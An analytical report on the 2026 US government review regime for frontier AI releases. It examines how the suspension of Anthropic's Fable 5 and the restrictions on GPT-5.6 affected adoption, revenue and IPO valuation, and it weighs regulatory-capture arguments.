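The White House doesn't seem to have answered the letter publicly, but a lawsuit makes its position clearer. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It then sued, and Allen (2026) announced the suit on September 2 in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages by mid-September, but that they revealed very little.

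Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms given to AI companies for taking part in a government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle
- the documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models
- the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found on the framework, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). For the framework itself, the office cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal government deliberations. The last exemption is an odd fit for a finished document that officials have previewed to outside companies, although a court might accept the other two.

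The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The administration does not appear to have published the framework since, so any developer that wasn't in the preview has only press reports to rely on.

### Who picks the first customers

The regime also affects whom a developer can sell to. In its public statement about GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed on June 26 that customers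 needed government clearance first.

Anthropic had faced the same kind of control in the spring, when the White House opposed its plan to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos Preview. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The government was therefore deciding which other customers could have a product it wanted to use itself.

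By July the administration was using Gold Eagle to dictate who could join both Anthropic's Glasswing program and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, according to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary.

At first the review process probably hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic sold its most capable model, Mythos 5, only to approved partners, whereas anyone could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 9. The difference narrowed in September, when OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

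Control over early access can also affect competition among customers, because a bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its software before a rival bank can. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" with no law or process behind it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one developer's model and block a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in one of the companies. It presents this as a hypothetical, without evidence that it has happened. But because the list of trusted partners is secret, a company that lost business this way would struggle to prove it.

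### Rivals outside the regime

The framework exempts open models that developers have already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise warns that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad.

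The exemption probably changes little, because a voluntary American framework would not have bound Moonshot or Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind the Kimi and Qwen models. Restricting these models would require other measures, such as trade restrictions on the companies or an official warning against using their products, both of which the administration has considered.

A delay of two or three weeks doesn't help a Chinese developer much if its models are months behind. It can even hurt a developer that relies on *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, because that developer has to wait for the American model too. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation.

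The framework doesn't apply to American developers of open models after release, but the wording that Axios reported doesn't settle what happens before it. Officials worried about a powerful open model would have to act before its release, because afterward it is too late. These developers therefore have the most reason to want to know how officials would treat an unreleased model, yet they are among those the White House mostly left out.

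#### Foreign customers

The risk of losing access may help outsiders more than the delays do. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. From June 26 to July 1, no foreign customer could openly buy either company's newest model.

This came as the administration was trying to sell American AI abroad through an export program Trump created in 2025. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* cited an industry source who said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the June order showed that the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework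 for Frontier AI* treated the American reviews as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on a foreign government.

These predictions about customers come from industry sources, which have an interest in opposing export controls. The reasoning is still reasonable, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it whatever Washington decides. No American developer of closed models can promise its customers the same continued access.

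How much this hurts Anthropic in particular depends on which risk customers think they face. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, suggested to Axios in June that the order might be a one-off and that other American companies might avoid Anthropic's problems. A foreign customer who believed that could add OpenAI as a second supplier. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 made that a weaker precaution, because a customer worried about US government action needs a backup that the US government can't restrict.

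## Sales, market share and valuation after the June 2026 order

Anthropic kept gaining business customers after the June 2026 order, though more slowly than in the spring. In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It is harder to say how the company would have done without the order.

Economists sometimes estimate an event's effect with a *natural experiment*, in which the event hits one firm and spares a similar one, whose results show roughly how the first would have done otherwise. The June 2026 order makes a poor natural experiment because the government asked OpenAI, the apparently spared firm, to restrict GPT-5.6 only two weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for the same customers. If 1 percent of businesses had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, the gap between the two would have changed by 2 percentage points, and a simple comparison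 would have counted the loss twice.

The order also interrupted only a small part of Anthropic's sales, since Fable 5 had been on the market for three days and the older models stayed on sale. The market changed in other ways that summer, as OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, Anthropic released a cheaper model called Opus 5 on July 24, and both companies soon cut prices.

### What Ramp's index measures

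The best monthly figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses. Its AI index gives the share of those businesses that paid each AI vendor in a given month. The June sample had more than 70,000 businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). A business that pays two vendors counts toward both shares. In the spring, 52 percent of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

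The table is compiled from Ramp's monthly letters. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the monthly changes that Ramp reported.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 34.4% | −10.0 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | −4.6 |
| April, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| April, new method | about 38.5% | about 39.6% | −1.1 |
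| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | about 43.7% | about 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |
| November | Spending up 5.5% | Spending down 6.2% | Not given |

April has two rows because Ramp changed its method on June 9, three days before the order, to capture more of what large companies spend. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April, and the press repeated the claim. Under the new method, Anthropic was still about a point behind in April and took the lead in May. Ramp often makes smaller revisions too. Its letter on the March figures put OpenAI's February lead at 11 points, a point more than its earlier figures imply.

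Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9 percent of them paid for AI in September, whereas a Census Bureau survey in the spring found that only 19.8 percent of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that Ramp's index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a business uses what it buys. An OpenAI spokesperson objected in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* that the company's big corporate customers don't pay by credit card. Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments, but only those that pass through Ramp.

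Two other limits matter more for judging the order. First, the sample contains only American businesses, so it can't show what foreign customers did, and they had the most reason to worry. Second, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue while its share of customers rose, because a few customers provide most of the revenue. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue (Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

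### Adoption before and after June

According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), Anthropic's share grew by 6.3 points in March, 3.8 in April and 2.5 in May. It grew by 1.4 points in June, the month of the order, then by 1.1 in July and 0.3 in August.

Anthropic's adoption grew more slowly after the order, but the slowdown had begun two months earlier. Between March and May, each month's gain was on average about 63 percent of the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have gained 3.8 points between May and October, which is exactly what it gained. A match this close is probably partly chance, because the forecast is crude and rests on three months that span a change of method. Still, the adoption figures show no sign that Anthropic lost American customers because of the order.

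The June figures could hardly have shown a loss, because a business that paid Anthropic on June 3 and left on June 13 still counted for the whole month. July is the better test, and Anthropic gained 1.1 points that month while OpenAI gained 0.2. OpenAI's share didn't rise in June, so American businesses don't seem to have rushed to add it as a backup either.

OpenAI's share rose by about 0.8 points in September, while Anthropic's didn't grow. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month, which seems a more likely cause than an order that had ended in June.

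Spending data from Slash, which, like Ramp, provides business cards, hint at a temporary loss. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "retook" the lead from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June. Spending would react faster than Ramp's count of customers. The figures could mean that some customers moved their work to OpenAI for a few weeks and then came back, or that a few large customers happened to buy more from OpenAI that month.

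SpaceX's AI division, which seems to have escaped restrictions, gained the most in proportion to its size. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose from less than 2 percent in February to 6.3 percent in October. Its 0.9-point gain in July was its largest in a year, which is consistent with it benefiting from its rivals' trouble. But it gained more than twice as much in October, long after that trouble had ended, and Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its ample computing power.

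### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly through the weeks of the order. Its annualized revenue rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

Growth seems to have slowed after July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That revenue equals about $67 billion a year, hardly more than the July figure. If both figures use the same accounting, Anthropic grew very little in August and September, when anyone could buy Fable 5.

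The timing suggests that competition did more damage than the order. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality for a time, and mentions the strength of Astra and complaints about Anthropic's recent Opus models. By late August, OpenAI's annualized revenue had jumped 35 percent in the quarter to more than $40 billion, which the Financial Times credited to the launch of GPT-5.6 after a sluggish start to the year. If that is right, the 13-day delay to that launch cost OpenAI money too.

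Anthropic may also have lost little in June because it was short of computing power. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* noted in the spring that the company was turning customers away because of the shortage. A developer in that position can use the chips it had set aside for a suspended model to serve customers of its other models. Anthropic was still worried about capacity in July, so this probably reduced the loss.

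### The weak demand for Fable 5

Businesses did not rush to use Fable 5 after the shutdown, even though the model was so powerful that the government had banned it. In its first month back, it made up only 6 percent of the *tokens* that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Developers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are fragments of text.

| July 2026 | Share of developer's tokens | Share of spending on developer's models |
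|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 23% |

Fable 5 brought in about three-quarters as much money as Sol, even though it had returned to general sale eight days before Sol's release. These figures come from a smaller group of businesses that leans toward technology companies, so Ramp thinks actual use of Fable 5 was lower still. Willison quotes a different Ramp figure, 8 percent of July spending. The ten models in that list add up to only 63 percent, so the two figures may differ mainly because of how spending that Ramp couldn't assign to a model is treated.

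Price is the best explanation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026). Sol cost half as much, and OpenAI soon cut that price by 20 percent. Ramp's share data imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models, while Sol's tokens cost slightly less than the average for OpenAI's models.

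Quality also mattered, mainly the quality of the alternatives. Ramp called Fable 5 the best model on the market, but Anthropic said Opus 5 came close to it at half the price. In late August, Fable 5's share of spending was still about 11 percent. Businesses didn't see enough in Fable 5 to pay twice as much as Opus 5 cost, though they were willing to pay for good models in general. In October, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol and Astra together took 69.5 percent of spending.

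The approval regime may have made Fable 5 a worse product. The filter that Anthropic added to end the order also blocks some harmless requests during ordinary programming, and engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers the filter put off.

Another complaint was about data retention. According to ZURB's *The Day a Coding Model Got Banned, and Your Roadmap Got Riskier*, Fable 5 kept customers' prompts and data for 30 days or more, which a law firm or a hospital might not accept. Mowshowitz also lists data retention among the model's problems and notes that Anthropic discusses it in its filing to go public.

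If officials required these terms, the lost sales are a cost of the approval regime, but if Anthropic chose them, the sales were lost because of an ordinary business decision. ZURB, a design firm, describes the terms as a feature of the model that the order shut down, so they probably came with the June 9 launch and not with the deal that ended the order. It is unclear whether officials had asked for them before the launch. Anthropic would have had its own reason to keep prompts, because a jailbreak is hard to investigate without a record of it.

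Buyers may also have feared that the government would switch Fable 5 off again. Forrester's *Total Recall* warned companies that the suspension had added a risk unrelated to what the model could do. Sol sold well just after a government restriction of its own, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because Sol's customers, unlike Fable 5's, had never lost a model they were using.

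Weak demand also limited what the shutdown cost Anthropic. At July's rate of sales, 11.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue is about $20 million a day, or $390 million over 19 days. That would be about 3 percent of its second-quarter revenue. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used an older Anthropic model instead.

### Whether government hostility raised demand

In June, Kharazian said of the order's effect on Anthropic, "If anything, it'll probably boost them" (TechCrunch, *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it*, 2026). His evidence was that Anthropic's best month for business adoption had been March, when the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. He added that a government attack on a particular model gives that model "a lot of aura".

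#### The dispute with the Pentagon

Claude was for a time the only AI model authorized for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated over the limits Anthropic wanted on the military's use of Claude until the evening of Friday, February 27. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label online while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was on the phone with Anthropic, proposing that it allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products.

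Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Many people were angry at OpenAI. That weekend Claude passed ChatGPT as the top app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Claude had been well outside the top ten a month earlier, KEYT reported.

Anthropic sued, and a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In April a federal appeals court declined to block the blacklisting while the case continued, according to Cravath (2026). By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

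#### Testing the claim

Anthropic's growth was already speeding up before the dispute. Its share rose by 2.8 points in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, and by 4.9 in February, a record at the time. Hegseth's announcement came on the second-to-last day of February, so it can explain almost none of those gains. March was Anthropic's best month, with a gain of 6.3 points, but this continued the trend, and growth accelerated less from February to March than from January to February.

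App rankings show that consumers responded to the dispute, but they were responding partly to OpenAI's decision to sign a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI did nothing comparable in June, and within two weeks it was under government restrictions as well.

The March label also left Anthropic's products on sale to everyone outside the government and its contractors, whereas the June 2026 order took two of them away. If anger at the government won Anthropic some customers in June and the shutdown lost it others, the two effects could have canceled out. Ramp's data show only that no boost appeared, since Anthropic gained less in June and July than in May. The weak demand for Fable 5 is also hard to reconcile with the idea of aura, because the banned model should have benefited the most.

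Kharazian had made a more modest claim in the spring, writing in Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* that businesses "shrugged off" the Pentagon's label. The data support that claim better. Anthropic may have gained in ways that sales figures don't capture. Semafor observed that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it was trying to hire.

The dispute also makes it harder to judge the effect of the June 2026 order. If the dispute added customers in March, part of the slowdown in April, May and June was a return to normal after an unusually good month.

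### Open-weight models and prices

Some commentators expected the shutdown to send American companies to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Ramp can't observe such a switch directly, so it counts the businesses that pay for platforms offering access to many models, including open ones. Among businesses that spend on AI, 4.5 percent used such a platform in January, 5.8 percent in June and 6.4 percent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) and the earlier letters.

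That is an increase of about 0.26 points a month before the order and 0.3 points a month after it, so the order seems to have made almost no difference. In June, 93.2 percent of the businesses on these platforms also paid Anthropic, so they hadn't abandoned it. Late in the year, open models still accounted for about 1 percent of business spending on AI, not counting companies that run the models on their own machines (Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*).

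Some companies did switch. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Thomson Reuters's technology chief spoke about cost and specialization, not the risk that the government might shut down a model.

Kharazian compares open models to budget airlines, which limit what the big carriers can charge even where few people fly with them. This matters here because, in standard economic models, a firm gains from its rivals' regulatory costs when those rivals sell less and the price rises. The average price businesses paid per million tokens instead fell 41 percent, from $1.15 to $0.68, between March and late summer, and another 21 percent in the month before Kharazian's November letter. Prices might have fallen even faster without the regime, but nobody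 was earning the scarcity profits that would make a regime worth provoking.

### What investors expected

When a government acts against a listed company, economists can look at how its share price moved that day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price in June.

Commentators at the time expected trouble for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, noted that the federal government had blacklisted the company twice, and asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the government's ability to switch off its main product overnight. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) warned that continued government hostility could make the shares harder to sell and might undo Anthropic's success with business customers.

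The most detailed estimate comes from FutureSearch, a company with an AI forecasting app. It published forecasts for Anthropic before the order, then reran them on June 18 and again after the order ended. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the results. In the table, the low end is the value FutureSearch gave Anthropic a 90 percent chance of exceeding, and the late end is the date by which it saw a 90 percent chance of an IPO.

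| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 90 days after the IPO, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Value 90 days after the IPO, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| IPO date, median | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| IPO date, late end | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

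FutureSearch concluded that the order had hardly changed the most likely outcome but had made bad ones worse. It reasoned that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order didn't touch. About three-quarters of the fall in the low end of its forecast had reversed by July. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last, because investors now knew that the government could shut down the company's best model.

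The stable median offers limited reassurance. FutureSearch raised its estimate for Anthropic because SpaceX went public in June at $1.77 trillion and was soon worth more than $2 trillion. Without SpaceX, the median might have fallen. The forecasts also come from a single company, and nobody had to bet money on them.

According to Mowshowitz, prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value already reflected its weaker models when they fell by about 4 percent in October on the news of its third-quarter revenue. For a $1 trillion company, that drop is $40 billion, about a hundred times the rough estimate of the Fable 5 sales that Anthropic lost in June. Investors care much more about a change in long-term growth than about three weeks of sales.

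### The November IPO

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering consisted of 980 million shares, nearly all of them sold by the company itself. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The banks handling the sale then bought another 147 million shares.

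The shares began trading on November 19 and opened at about $111, 34 percent above the IPO price (Euronews (2026), *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the IPO price, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Private investors set Anthropic's last valuation before the order, $965 billion, on May 28, two weeks earlier (Anthropic 2026). The IPO price was about 55 percent higher. Revenue growth can explain most of the increase. The May valuation was about 21 times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, and the IPO price was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors had come to see the company as much riskier because of the government, they would probably have paid a lower multiple.

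This is only a rough check. Private and public valuations count shares differently, and enthusiasm for AI companies rose and fell during those six months for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Investors had also seen the order end and the government restrict OpenAI too. By November they could treat government review as a risk for the whole industry, though Anthropic's filing still had to warn them about it. The fears in June were about an order with no end date, and an IPO held while Fable 5 was still off the market might have gone quite differently.

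## What the companies and their critics say

Almost everyone who has said whether Anthropic wanted or gained from an approval regime has money or a reputation at stake. Their statements are still useful, especially when a speaker admits something that hurts their own side.

### The capture accusation

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, six months before the company announced Mythos. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had just published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting startups.

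In Stigler's version of regulatory capture, a whole industry gets rules that serve it. Sacks, by contrast, accused a single company of frightening the public into adopting rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

The charge has a commercial logic. Anthropic sells closed models at high prices, so cheap open-weight models threaten it more than they threaten a company that earns its money elsewhere. Strict testing rules might also stop a startup, and an open-weight developer couldn't obey an order to withdraw a model.

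In July 2026 Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to claims that Chinese open models are tainted by intellectual property theft, and he pointed out that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers. If American companies avoided those models as a result, Anthropic would face less competition on price, whether or not the accusation is true.

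Sacks has interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist, and venture-backed startups benefit from cheap models and light rules. In 2025 he was also an official campaigning against state AI laws, a campaign Anthropic was resisting, and in June 2026 he defended the administration's order against the company. He explains who might benefit from strict rules, but he doesn't seem to have offered direct evidence of Anthropic's intent, such as an internal document.

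On another podcast, quoted by AsiaOne in June, Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". But he conceded that "there was some truth to it", because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities. Sacks had every reason to call the warning a hoax, so his concession is better evidence that the danger was real than anything Anthropic said about its own product.

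#### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes this as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

The company made that suggestion conditional on its global peers agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the deal. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from Anthropic's public filing in October that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company that cared only about profit would insist on those conditions, but so would a sincere one that expected pausing alone to let less careful developers take the lead. The post is therefore poor evidence of the company's motive.

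A warning can be accurate and still work as an advertisement. Officials thought GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability even though OpenAI described it in reassuring terms, so they were evidently not relying on alarming publicity alone. The warnings don't seem to have led to many sales of Fable 5, but they may have helped Anthropic in ways that are harder to measure, such as getting its executives meetings with bank chiefs and cabinet members.

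### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" offers a way to think about mixed motives. Some American towns and counties banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help those politicians.

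The two groups may disagree about the details of a rule, and those details can show who is getting what they want. A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act led to a requirement that new coal power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and plants could have achieved much of that by switching to low-sulfur coal from the West. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the East wanted scrubbers because the requirement gave power companies less reason to switch.

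In 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, applied Yandle's phrase to AI, casting AI executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. But one company can play both parts. Amodei may believe every warning he gives, and Anthropic may still profit from the rules that follow. A cynical company could also campaign for a rule and lose money on it. Neither Anthropic's sincerity nor a loss from the approval regime would therefore prove the other.

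Yandle's account suggests paying less attention to the reasons a company gives and more to the kind of rule it asks for.

### The rules Anthropic has asked for

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google supported the idea, the Washington Examiner reported, while Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country couldn't wait for Congress to act. The Senate dropped the provision that July. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53. The law costs a frontier developer little and exempts smaller firms from its heaviest duties, so the endorsement is weak evidence of either sacrifice or a plan to crush startups.

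Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that the company prefers weak laws because it opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The argument leaves out that Anthropic told the governor, after legislators amended the bill, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments did make the bill easier on developers, so Lansing has a point that Anthropic pushed toward weaker rules.

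Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says no lab has pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic. The company has proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. Yet it objected when the government took Fable 5 off the market. In a statement that night, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the June 2026 order met none of those standards, and that applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

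These positions are consistent. A restaurant owner can favor health inspections and still object when an inspector closes the kitchen without giving a reason. The positions also serve Anthropic's interests, because published standards and a right of appeal would protect the company from officials who dislike it.

Some outsiders shared the objection. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. But he works for an AI security company, and security firms are among the businesses that wanted the models back.

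#### The draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is the best evidence of the rules the company wants, because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers rather than the public.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot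 Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

The department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The bill would also override state frontier AI laws such as SB 53.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim attributes the bill to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill contained policies the company had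 advocated since June. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and would change.

The draft fits poorly with Sacks's version of the capture charge. Cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would do little to keep startups out of the market, and a company trying to use regulation as a barrier would want audits to be expensive. The draft fits better with ordinary self-interest, because a court hearing would help whichever developer had the worst relations with the administration, and in 2026 that was Anthropic. A hearing requirement like this would have made the June 2026 order hard to defend on the public evidence, although it isn't clear that the draft would stop officials from using export controls instead.

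#### What Anthropic lost

People often cite Anthropic's losses in reply to the charge of regulatory capture. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and the company lost Pentagon business under an agreement worth up to $200 million, less than half a percent of its annualized revenue in May. It also had to fight its "supply chain risk" designation in court. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

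The losses show that Anthropic didn't control the regime it got, since a regulator that a company has captured doesn't usually ban that company's best product. But Anthropic may still have sought an advantage, because a company can lobby for one kind of rule and end up with another.

### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for something close to an approval regime. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not slow down small startups or open-source projects.

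OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and had the best model on the market, so the licensing idea drew the same accusation that Sacks later made against Anthropic. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was then giving away the weights of its models, which strict licensing might have stopped.

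By May 2025 Altman's views had changed considerably. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how a heavy-handed system of prior approval would affect America's position in the AI race, Altman said it would be disastrous. OpenAI also backed the attempt to bar state AI laws. In June 2026 it objected to the government's control over who could use GPT-5.6.

The timing of OpenAI's statements fits the cynical explanation that it favored licensing while it was ahead and opposed it once it had serious competitors, but it also fits other explanations. A different administration was in office by 2025, and a licensing agency with published standards differs from officials approving customers one at a time. If Anthropic can support a statutory process and object to the June 2026 order without contradicting itself, OpenAI can make a similar argument about its 2023 proposal and its 2026 complaint. Altman's 2025 answer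 to Cruz is harder to reconcile with the 2023 proposal because he rejected prior approval more generally.

While waiting for permission to sell Sol, OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. That account deserves the same caution as Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Smaller and open-source developers

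In the summer of 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it, and according to Axios, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. Amodei replied in a blog post that the company had never called for banning open models, and that the less capable ones were "a public good". He added that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do little to stop hostile governments, but he wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to authoritarian countries.

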